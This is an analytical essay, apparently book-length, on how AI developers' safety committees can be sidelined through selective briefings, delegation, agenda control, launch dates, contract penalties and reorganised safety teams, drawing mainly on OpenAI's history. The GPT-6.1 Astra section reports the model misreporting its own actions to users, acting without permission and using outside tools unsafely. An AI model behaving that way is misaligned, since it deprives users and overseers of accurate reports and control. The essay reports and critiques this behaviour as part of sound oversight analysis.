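In winter 2022 (presumably at the end of the year, once GPT-4 existed), Altman told OpenAI's board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the DSB had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the summary of Keach Hagey's reporting.

TBPN Digest (2025) adds that Toner discovered the discrepancy by asking for the documentation, but it is a weak source that misspells McCauley's name in the same passage. Mowshowitz also tells the story in *OpenAI #12*, but he takes it from Hagey, as TBPN Digest probably does, so the three are probably one account. None of them names the features, says whether OpenAI released the two unapproved ones, or gives Altman's side.

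This may have been an innocent mistake, since two requests may still have been pending and a busy chief executive could confuse "submitted" with "approved". The DSB's procedures may have added to the confusion. Toner said in her video deposition for the Musk trial that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's live coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

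Whatever its cause, a false report that specialists approved the features can do more damage than silence, because it gives directors a reason to stop asking whether anyone reviewed them. The false report also distinguishes this case from the India test, which Altman left out of his briefing, and from the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, which was about whether a review was needed. If Toner did check the documents, she could do so only because the DSB kept records and she knew to ask for them.

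### Toner's wider complaint and OpenAI's reply

In her May 2024 podcast interview, Toner made the broader accusation that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked (Meyer (2024), *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). She said he had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident, so the four directors who dismissed him took years to stop believing him (Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). McCauley similarly testified at the trial that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it (Local News Matters).

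OpenAI replied that it was disappointed to see Toner return to these issues, and pointed to a review the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, wrote that the lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents, and that they themselves had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

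The reply mostly addresses a different question, because WilmerHale's conclusion concerns why the directors dismissed Altman. Toner agrees with much of that conclusion. She told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety (Fortune (2023)). But a board can lose trust in someone because of what he told it about safety procedures. WilmerHale's list of things that did not motivate the directors includes statements to investors, customers and partners, but not statements to the board. The published summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust without explaining what caused that loss, as Fortune (2024) noted at the time.

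Altman told the court he believed he was trustworthy. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He had earlier described the board as "sort of just neglected" during a wild 2023, according to Chan and Keaten's report from Davos (2024). Neglect could explain why a board heard too little, but it explains less well a specific claim that three approvals existed when there was only one.

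### What a briefing can leave out

Management can mislead a committee without saying anything false. Suppose a model passes 190 of 200 safety tests, and the briefing reports a pass rate of 95%. If all ten failures come from the twelve tests of whether the model helps people break into computers, the model has failed 83% of the tests that matter most. A director who reads only the briefing will probably approve the launch.

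Long reporting lines make it more likely that doubts will be filtered out before they reach the committee. Under OpenAI's first preparedness plan, from late 2023, a specialist team sent a monthly report to an internal advisory group, which analysed it and sent recommendations to Altman and the board, according to The Edge Singapore. Every stage rightly shortens the material, since directors can't read everything, but the people who shorten it also decide which doubts are too minor to pass on.

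Staff also choose which tests to run. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, so even a complete summary of its tests could not have included a result. Toner told the court that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. Without a standard list of tests, a committee will find it hard to notice that one is missing.

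Directors could learn a lot about a model by using it themselves. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark was an OpenAI customer, writes that he received GPT-4 by email in August 2022 as part of what OpenAI called a "private preview". He came away with the impression that the board had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get round its safeguards. This is one tester's impression, but if he was right, a customer knew more about the weakness of GPT-4's safeguards than the people responsible for overseeing the model.

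### Waiting for the next meeting

If a committee meets every 13 weeks, as many boards do, a model that is ready one week after a meeting has to wait 12 weeks for the next one unless someone else can approve it. Few companies would leave a finished product idle for that long, so the rules normally let a delegate decide between meetings. The delegate might be the committee's chair or, less reassuringly, a company executive.

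Letting a delegate act between committee meetings is sensible for the occasional urgent case, but the exception can soon cover most cases. This could happen, for example, if the delegate may act whenever the next meeting is more than three weeks away and models become ready at an even rate through the year.

| Weeks between meetings | Longest wait | Average wait | Share of launches that go to the delegate |
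|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 77% |
| 6 | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 50% |
| 4 | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 25% |
| 2 | 2 weeks | 1 week | 0% |

With quarterly meetings, the full committee sees fewer than a quarter of the launches, even though nobody has tried to avoid the committee. If management also chooses when a model counts as ready, it can send nearly all launches to the delegate.

A deadline for papers makes the calendar stricter. If papers are due two weeks before a meeting, a model that is ready one week before it misses the deadline and waits 14 weeks for the following meeting. Management will then ask the committee to accept late papers. The committee must either accept less time to read them or be responsible for a three-month delay.

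An email that Altman sent OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 shows ordinary timing pressure. Willison quotes him as writing that OpenAI would like to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it "soon, before Stability [AI, a rival developer] or someone else does". Altman told the directors beforehand and promised more discussion at the next meeting, which counts in his favour. But rivals rarely time their releases to suit a board's meetings, and if one had released first, waiting for the next meeting would have looked like a mistake.

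### How exceptions become the usual path

A delegate's interim approval lets a model launch before the committee can meet. If the model gains a million users a week, it will have 12 million by a meeting 12 weeks later. Most committees would ratify the delegate's decision rather than withdraw a model that popular. Management then has a precedent for the next interim approval.

Emergency exceptions tend to expand because they are defined too broadly. A company needs to be able to fix a security hole on a Sunday without calling directors. But an exception for any "urgent business need" will also cover responding to a competitor's announcement, and at a company that competes on speed, it will cover most launches. A narrower exception would let staff restrict or withdraw a model immediately without approval, but never give more people access to it.

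Under deemed consent, the committee approves a launch by failing to object within a set period. This protects management from a committee that never answers, but it also counts members' absence as approval. If the period is ten calendar days and management sends a 300-page file on 22 December, the launch is approved on 1 January, perhaps before anyone has opened the file. A fail-closed default avoids this by blocking the launch unless the committee approves it, but one ill or obstructive director may then be able to hold up the company.

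All three devices can be reasonable when a committee adopts them, so a good check is to count how often management uses them. Delegates, emergencies and silence are exceptions if they account for two of a year's twenty launches. At fifteen, they are the usual procedure, and the committee is mostly reviewing decisions that other people have made.

### Launch now or never

Suppose a committee values launching a model now at −4, because a known flaw would probably hurt some users. It values a six-week delay to fix the flaw at +3, and cancelling the model at −6, because it thinks the public would lose something useful. If management offers all three options, the committee chooses the delay. If management offers only launch or cancellation, the committee votes for launch, which it values seven points less than the delay. This happens even though its members have read an accurate file, had plenty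 of time and voted freely.

Political scientists call the person who chooses the options an agenda setter. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power this gives. They considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single figure to the voters. The law normally sets a fallback budget that applies if a majority rejects the proposal. Each voter compares the proposal only with the fallback, so the official asks for the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

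For a single voter, the arithmetic is simple. Say she would ideally spend $10 million, and dislikes overspending and underspending by the same amount equally. If the fallback is $8 million, she will accept anything up to $12 million. If the fallback is zero and the schools would close, she will accept up to $20 million. In general,

largest acceptable budget = 2 × ideal budget − fallback

as long as the fallback is below her ideal. The worse the fallback, the more the official can get.

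Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a replacement so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one. Similarly, a committee could unanimously approve a launch that every member would rather have delayed.

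Evidence from Oregon supports the theory. Before 1987, many of the state's school districts had a fallback budget of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The mechanism needs only a bad fallback and one party that writes the proposal, though the effect may differ in size for four directors, who, unlike voters in a school election, can speak directly to the chief executive.

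A committee can escape the trap if it doubts that refusal is final. In the example, if management would respond to a rejection by fixing the flaw and returning in six weeks, the committee should reject the launch, because the delay is worth +3. Oregon allowed a limited number of further votes after a failed one, and *If at First You Don't Succeed*, by Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, uses a model to estimate how much officials learned from a defeat. An AI developer's management would also learn from refusals, and after two or three it would know roughly how small a concession would win approval.

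The theory also points to a weakness in fail-closed defaults. Under these defaults, the model stays unreleased if the committee says nothing, which is safe. But if it stays unreleased indefinitely, the fallback is worse, and management can use that to pressure the committee. A fixed hold, for example six weeks followed by a new hearing, keeps the model unreleased without making refusal look like cancellation.

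### Testing the remedies

Giving the committee direct access to evaluators is the strongest remedy for selective briefings. Members could then read the raw results and question the people who ran the tests, without managers in the room. One conversation could have revealed the ten failures hidden by the 95% pass rate. Outside assessors need the same direct route to the committee.

Informal access to employees is a poor substitute for a formal right to interview them. In Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, after Murati complained to Altman about his management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. She later took her complaints to directors anyway. When they dismissed Altman, they said little about why, largely to protect her as their source, so they could not defend the decision publicly. Robertson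 and colleagues report that Murati herself criticised the board for not following "a process that could be trusted". A formal right for the committee to interview any employee would make such conversations routine, so no one would have to hide that they had happened.

A committee also needs people who can understand what it hears. OpenAI's directors in 2022 and 2023 grew frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge the risks of GPT models, and the board spent a year deadlocked over which safety expert to add, according to TBPN Digest. Hiring staff would help more than adding one expert director. Four directors who each work two days a month provide 96 days a year, whereas two full-time analysts provide about 440. The committee has to hire the analysts itself and have a budget that management can't cut, because analysts who hope for a promotion from management will be careful about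 what they write.

Credible advisers can partly make up for a committee's lack of expertise. Lupia (1992) extended the agenda-setter problem to voters who know less than the setter and aren't sure what the setter wants, and included endorsements that voters could believe. A director who can't follow a technical file can still learn a lot from whether the chief tester will sign it, but only if the tester is free to refuse.

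A minimum review time, for example ten working days between the file's arrival and the decision, prevents management from first briefing the committee on the evening before a launch. It delays each launch by up to two weeks, or less if the company uses the time for other preparations. On its own, the rule is easy to defeat, because management can send a thin file on the first day and the troubling results on the ninth.

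The review period should therefore start only when the file is complete. Under European merger control, the European Commission's deadline begins after it receives a complete notification, and the merger counts as approved if the Commission then fails to decide in time. Companies often spend months in preliminary talks about what the file must contain. A similar rule could let a safety committee block a launch by always asking for one more document. Publishing a list of required documents and giving the committee only a few days to object that something is missing would limit this.

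None of these measures helps if the committee can only vote yes or no. It also needs the power to add options, such as a delay, a smaller first group of users or a launch without one risky feature. On paper, OpenAI's SSC has much of this power, since it can require mitigation measures short of halting a release. But someone has to work out how long a fix will take and whether it will be enough. If only management's engineers can do that, they can report that a six-week fix will take nine months, so the committee needs its own staff for this remedy too.

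However, Romer and Rosenthal point out that letting one party control the agenda always produces a decision, while open majority voting may not. With three directors and three options, one majority may prefer delay to launch, another cancellation to delay, and a third launch to cancellation, so whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers a different one. A committee that can add options therefore needs a rule for ending the argument, preferably one that holds the model back for a fixed period.

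### When a stricter committee hears less

Some directors and executives argue that adversarial oversight defeats itself, because managers tell a hostile committee as little as they can. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, 2007) models this problem for a board that both advises and supervises the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also supervise him more closely. He may share less with an independent board because it is a tougher supervisor, so shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

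Suppose a manager finds a worrying test result six weeks before a launch. The committee's advice would be worth 3 points to her, and she would lose 20 points from a delay. A lenient committee orders a delay in 10% of such cases, an expected loss of 2 points, so she gains 1 point on average by reporting the result. A strict committee orders a delay in 30% of cases, an expected loss of 6 points, so she would lose 3 points on average by reporting the result and keeps quiet.

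OpenAI's history fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Toner and Altman had clashed frequently since she joined the board in 2021, according to anonymous sources cited by Fortune, so Altman may have told the directors less because he found them hostile, or they may have become hostile because he told them too little. Toner testified that she was used to the board not being well informed, and that this led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

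The theory applies less well to a safety committee than to an ordinary board. Adams and Ferreira assume that the chief executive can choose what to disclose, and they measure success by what shareholders gain. A safety committee exists partly to impose costs that shareholders would rather avoid, and a company can make disclosure to it compulsory. Suppose the manager loses 10 points if the committee finds out that she hid the result. She loses 3 points on average by reporting to the strict committee, so reporting is better for her if the chance of discovery is above 30%. Direct access to evaluators raises that chance, so the committee can be strict and still hear bad news.

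Someone who wants to avoid a veto can also choose not to run a test that might lead to one. The committee then has no result to consider, even though nobody has hidden anything. To prevent this, the committee needs the power to order tests as well as review their results, and enough technical help to know which tests to order.

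## Announced dates and contracts that raise the cost of refusal

Management can make a delay very expensive even when a committee is free to order one. Suppose a company announces a launch for 1 June and promises partners the model by that day. A six-week delay requested on 25 May would cost the company far more than one requested in March. Nobody has misled the committee members or limited their vote, but they now have a stronger reason to approve the launch.

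### When refusal is worth its cost

A committee that weighs costs refuses a launch when the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of refusal:

probability × harm > cost of refusal

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If a delay would remove the risk and cost the company $40 million, the committee should order it. Management then announces a launch date and signs contracts with penalties for late delivery, which together add $90 million to the cost of a delay. A delay now costs $130 million, more than the expected harm, so the committee approves the model even though its risk hasn't changed.

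Dividing the cost of refusal by the harm gives the highest risk the committee will accept. In the table, missing the announced date adds $30 million to the cost of refusal, and the contract penalties add $60 million.

| Situation | Cost of refusal | Highest risk accepted | Decision at a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date, no contracts | $40 million | 0.8% | Refuse |
| Public date | $70 million | 1.4% | Refuse |
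| Public date and penalties | $130 million | 2.6% | Approve |
| The same, but a substitute model halves the loss | $65 million | 1.3% | Refuse |

Together, the date and the contracts more than triple the level of risk the committee will accept. They matter even more if a delay would remove only part of the risk. If six weeks of work would halve the risk, the delay is worth $50 million, so the public date alone is enough to change the decision.

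The rule treats every dollar the company loses as a real cost, but a penalty is partly a transfer. If a developer pays a partner $60 million, the partner gains $60 million, and the public loses only what the delay wasted, such as staff time and advertising. A committee acting for the public should therefore count much less than the full penalty, which will be hard for directors who are also responsible for the company's finances.

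Announced dates and contracts can put pressure on the safety committee without anyone acting in bad faith. Sales staff promise dates because customers ask for them, and may never think about the committee. Managers who used such commitments deliberately to pressure the committee would be taking a risk, since the company has to pay the penalties if the committee refuses anyway.

### A mandate that excludes money

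OpenAI's SSC must decide safety questions based only on the company's mission, without regard to stockholders' financial interests. If its members follow this strictly, they will ignore the cost of refusal. For example, they might reject any model with more than a 1% chance of causing harm on this scale. They would then reject a model with a 2% chance whether refusal costs $40 million or $130 million. Management also has less reason to raise the cost deliberately, because doing so wouldn't change the committee's decision.

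Pressure from an announced date or contract can affect the estimate of risk. Test results might be consistent with a risk anywhere from 0.5% to 4%, and people who would have to explain a broken contract will find the lower figures easier to believe. If the limit is 1%, revising the estimate from 1.2% to 0.9% turns a refusal into an approval without anyone having to mention money.

OpenAI's rule against weighing financial interests in safety decisions binds directors and committee members, but not the managers who set launch dates and arrange the tests. A fixed date leaves less time for testing, so the file the committee receives may look reassuring because the testers ran out of time to find a fault. Kolter, who attends the company board's meetings as an observer, is also likely to hear revenue forecasts that he then has to disregard.

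### GPT-4o's launch date

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the company's first big chance to apply its new preparedness procedure. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date that OpenAI's leaders had set. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, according to the report, which the Sun Journal republished.

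The testers did the evaluations in one week. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said this was enough to complete them but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested extensively inside and outside the company and would allow more time in future.

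The launch date mattered more than the party invitations, since a party is easy to cancel. The date left the internal Safety Advisory Group little time to analyse the results, and the preparedness team warned the group of this in advance.

In April, the team's representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This is the situation in the table's last row. If the team had refused to approve the newer version, OpenAI would have lost its improvements but could still have gone ahead with the launch. The plan was good if the earlier version had passed equally demanding tests, but the report doesn't establish that it had.

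OpenAI could also launch only part of the product. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that the company postponed the model's voice functions until the autumn for further safety tests. OpenAI kept its launch date, but the delay disappointed users who had expected the voice functions at launch.

The GPT-4o release shows how a date that management sets before testing can determine how long the testing takes. It doesn't show a committee giving in to the cost of refusal, since OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee did not exist when the model came out. Many employees also expected the model to pass, and there is no evidence that the tests missed a catastrophic danger.

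### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months to test GPT-4, but some had less than a week to test o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, which also tested o3, wrote that it did so in a relatively short time.

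OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This may be true, because a machine can run a set of questions overnight that once took people weeks.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the reply. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day if they haven't found it yet. The probability that they find it within t days is

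1 − e^(−t/60)

This gives a probability of about 95% for a 180-day test and 11% for a seven-day test. If automation makes the testers ten times faster, they can do 70 days' work in seven, and the probability rises to 69%. So even a tenfold speedup would not make up for the lost time in this example. Automation also helps least with dangers nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI didn't always keep to its announced dates. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone could download, a week before its planned launch. He said the company needed time for more safety tests and wasn't sure how long they would take. It was the model's second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI was evidently willing to break a public date in this case. It was giving the model away, so it had no sales to lose, and it could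 not have withdrawn the weights after publishing them.

### Why OpenAI could afford to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

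Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests and sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. According to the passage quoted in Reece (2026), *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. CBS News reported that the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, in that it gave up less easily, and that Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

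Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that dropping a model just before the conference would hurt and that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

But OpenAI still had many other products to sell. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market since the beginning of September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had followed the week before the conference. At the conference, the company presented more than 20 products and features, according to Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*. One was Dots, an assistant that runs on Astra and works in the background.

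Another was GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to Astra in several of OpenAI's own tests at a fifth of the price. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests long computer tasks, it scored 2.1 points less than Astra at about a seventh of the cost per task. Altman said customers had been asking for a faster, cheaper Astra, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026). A model that met this demand was a decent substitute for a more capable flagship, though OpenAI still recommended Astra for the hardest scientific work. OpenAI also said that GPT-6.1 Sol kept to explicit restrictions more reliably than GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within its authority.

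Releasing the model would also have been unusually awkward. The Hugging Face breach had become public in July, and Altman had joined other executives in calling for slower development. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and that AI executives were about to meet President Trump. OpenAI would have had to explain why it was launching a model that its own tests found more deceptive than the last one. That month, refusing the launch may have protected the company's reputation more than it harmed sales.

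Investors had less influence than they might have had a few months later. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing for expected stock market listings. By late September, Altman was saying he had no date in mind for a listing and that it was time to put safety and the mission first, according to ABC Color's *Altman asegura que no tiene "un plazo en mente"* (2026). If OpenAI had been selling shares that week based on an October launch, it would have had much more to lose.

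### Who made the decision

The published accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming a person or body. Jain explained it, and Beaumont writes that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without a regulator. None of these accounts mentions the SSC. The pause in training doesn't explain the decision, since 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that OpenAI said the pause had not affected GPT-6.1 Astra.

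So OpenAI can refuse to launch a nearly finished model, even at an inconvenient moment. But what happened in September doesn't show whether the SSC can make it refuse. OpenAI's leaders decide first, and if they conclude that a model isn't ready, the committee has nothing to veto.

The veto might have worked without anyone using it. Managers may have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to refuse and wanted to avoid the embarrassment, or they may have had other reasons. Only the company's internal records could show which. Better evidence that the veto works would be a case where the committee stopped a launch that management wanted and that was expensive to delay.

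### Keeping refusal affordable

The simplest remedy is not to announce a launch date until the committee has cleared the model. OpenAI's conference suggests this is practical, because the company set a date for the event and could fill it with whatever was ready. Internal dates need some control too, since the pressure on GPT-4o's testers came from a date set by the company's leaders. But testers also need a date to plan around. Before GPT-4o, the preparedness team ran rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company can give its staff a target date for the tests and leave the launch date open.

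Contracts can depend on clearance in two ways. Under a clearance condition, the developer owes the partner a model only once the committee has approved it. Merger agreements can similarly be conditional on approval by competition authorities. Under a safety-delay term, the developer must still deliver the model but pays no penalty for lateness if the committee ordered the delay. A clearance condition protects the committee better, but partners accept a safety-delay term more readily because they still have a right to the model eventually.

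A partner will worry that the developer will call every engineering problem a safety delay. The contract can address this by requiring the committee, not management, to state in writing that it ordered the delay on safety grounds. It can also let the partner leave with a refund after, say, 90 days. The refund makes a long delay more expensive, but the committee can order a short one without triggering it. OpenAI's agreements with partners are largely private, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain such terms.

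Management may prefer a contract with a delay penalty even when it has no wish to pressure the committee. Suppose a partner will pay $300 million for a model with a guaranteed date, but wants a 2% discount, or $6 million, if the contract excuses safety delays. If the committee delays one launch in twenty, a $60 million penalty costs only $3 million on average, so the company saves money by accepting the penalty. But a committee that weighs the cost of delay against the risk of launching will then accept a risk 1.2 percentage points higher, and much of the resulting harm would fall on people outside the contract. The company's rules therefore need to require a term excusing safety delays, because sales staff have no reason to ask for one.

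Unlike announced dates and contracts, launch bonuses affect the information the committee receives more than its assessment of the consequences of refusing. If 200 employees each receive $100,000 when a model launches by the end of June, a delay past that date saves the company $20 million. But the people who run the tests and write the briefing may be among those who lose the money, which could affect what they report. A company can instead pay the bonus when the committee receives a complete file, whatever the committee decides. This preserves the bonus's purpose, which is to encourage employees to finish work on time. Employees who own shares would still have a financial interest in approval, since a successful launch can raise the shares' value.

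A reserve for delay lets the company pay for a refusal, though it doesn't make the refusal cheaper. Suppose a developer plans four big launches a year, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of a delay costing $40 million. A reserve of $80 million covers two delays, which is enough in about 97% of years. If public dates and contract penalties raise the cost of each delay to $130 million, covering two delays takes $260 million. It therefore makes sense to change the contracts before building the reserve.

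The fallback plan for GPT-4o may be the most useful remedy, because it reduces what the company loses if the committee refuses a model. A company that always has a cleared model ready can still hold its event and give its partners something to sell. The substitute must already have passed its own review, or the committee will have to approve it in a hurry instead.

### The case for giving dates

Customers have good reasons to want release dates. A bank moving its customer service to a new model has to train staff and test its own software, and may have to end a contract with another supplier. Investors need to know when revenue will arrive, and a company that borrowed to build data centres has to make its payments on fixed days. A developer that says only "when it's ready" will lose some of these customers to a rival that names a month.

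Keeping release dates secret can also harm safety. Companies that defend computer networks need warning before a model with strong hacking skills becomes widely available, and outside researchers need time to prepare their tests.

A developer can meet much of this need with a conditional date, such as "not before October, and only after safety clearance". Once the committee has approved the model, the developer can promise a firm date a few weeks away, which gives customers time to prepare. Some customers will still choose a rival that has already promised a firm date. Jackson says of OpenAI's decision that Anthropic might take advantage of a delay, and that companies further behind have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns. If a rule made every developer wait for clearance, a careful company would lose fewer customers to a careless one.

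## Changing the committee or the standard it applies

Even a committee that could bear the consequences of refusing a launch can lose its veto in practice if the committee or its safety standard changes. This can happen without any change to the clause that grants the veto. The board above the committee can replace its members, dissolve it, or break up the staff who supply its evidence. Members can resign until too few are left to vote. The company can also rewrite the safety standard shortly before the committee has to apply it.

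Many changes to a committee or its standard are innocent. Directors retire, companies reorganise their teams, and a standard written for the models of 2023 needs revision. A change deserves suspicion when it comes just before a contested decision and makes a refusal less likely.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no higher body could overrule it.

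Altman went home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees had money at stake, because they were due to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

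The directors agreed within five days to bring Altman back. Hetzner notes that only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat. Taylor and Summers joined D'Angelo on the new board, and Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

The directors gave up their seats to keep the company together, although the nonprofit still legally controlled it. They had dismissed the chief executive over trust, not as a safety veto. Employees could also threaten to resign if a committee stopped a popular launch, though they are less likely to resign over one delayed model than over a chief executive.

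The directors had said very little about their reasons, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an unexplained accusation. Their threat doesn't show that they opposed safety. A committee that publishes a specific safety reason for refusing a launch would have a better chance of keeping employees' support.

Toner says Altman had already tried to change the board's membership. In October 2023 she published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to Hetzner, she told a podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. Altman said the same week that he disagreed with her recollection. Replacing her with an ally could have saved Altman's job, because the vote to dismiss him would have tied 3–3.

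The new board never released a full report of the law firm's investigation into the dismissal. Altman told The New Yorker he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on it. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Whoever is right, new directors can't learn much from an earlier board's experience without a written account of it.

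Toner and McCauley concluded from the episode that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". OpenAI has since created the SSC, but the nonprofit's board still chooses the committee's members and can replace them. As of April 2026, all but one of that board's members also sat on the board of the for-profit company that the SSC oversees, according to The New Yorker.

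### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight experts to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google ended the council nine days after announcing it. The company told Vox that the council could not work as it had wanted.

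Google could end the council as easily as it had created it, and it did so because of a dispute about one member. The council had no veto and had not yet given any advice, so Google wasn't escaping an unwelcome decision.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board of outside experts. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones for schools. The plan was much broader than the trial, and the board had not reviewed it. Members said they had begged the company to hold back.

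Nine members resigned. By then Axon had paused the project. Rick Smith, its founder and chief executive, said the announcement was meant to start a public discussion and that the drone was an idea, not a product. He regretted that the members had left before the company could answer their technical questions.

The board's vote was advisory, so Axon could ignore it. The members' public opposition probably had more influence than their vote, since the company paused within days of the announcement. But members can resign only once, and the company then chooses their successors. Axon later set up a new advisory council. Directors who owe a company confidentiality, as the SSC's members do, may be unable to explain publicly why they resigned.

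### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

A company can leave a committee in place but weaken the staff it depends on. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to the newspaper, this was weeks after the breach of Hugging Face, and OpenAI had called it "streamlining" before a stock market listing.

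OpenAI denied the Financial Times' claim that it had disbanded its preparedness team. A spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Engadget, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Engadget, which had repeated the claim, apologised for the error and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team.

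Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin adds that nobody disputes the report's claim that OpenAI had assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI's statement is consistent with this claim, but also with a team that still exists and has lost its leader. OpenAI did not say in the statement whether anyone below Jain is now responsible for the team as a whole.

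This matters to a veto because dangers can combine. A model might be just below the limit in both cybersecurity and self-improvement, and a specialist in each could report that their own area was acceptable. Someone has to ask what the model could do with both abilities. Jain may do this herself, but she also has to manage the rest of the company's safety work.

OpenAI had reorganised its safety staff several times before:

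| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people |
| July 2024 | It moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the preparedness team, to another research role |
| October 2024 | It disbanded the AGI readiness team and absorbed its staff into other teams |
| Early 2026 | It disbanded the mission alignment team and moved its seven employees |
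| July 2026 | Heidecke, the head of safety, left as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president |

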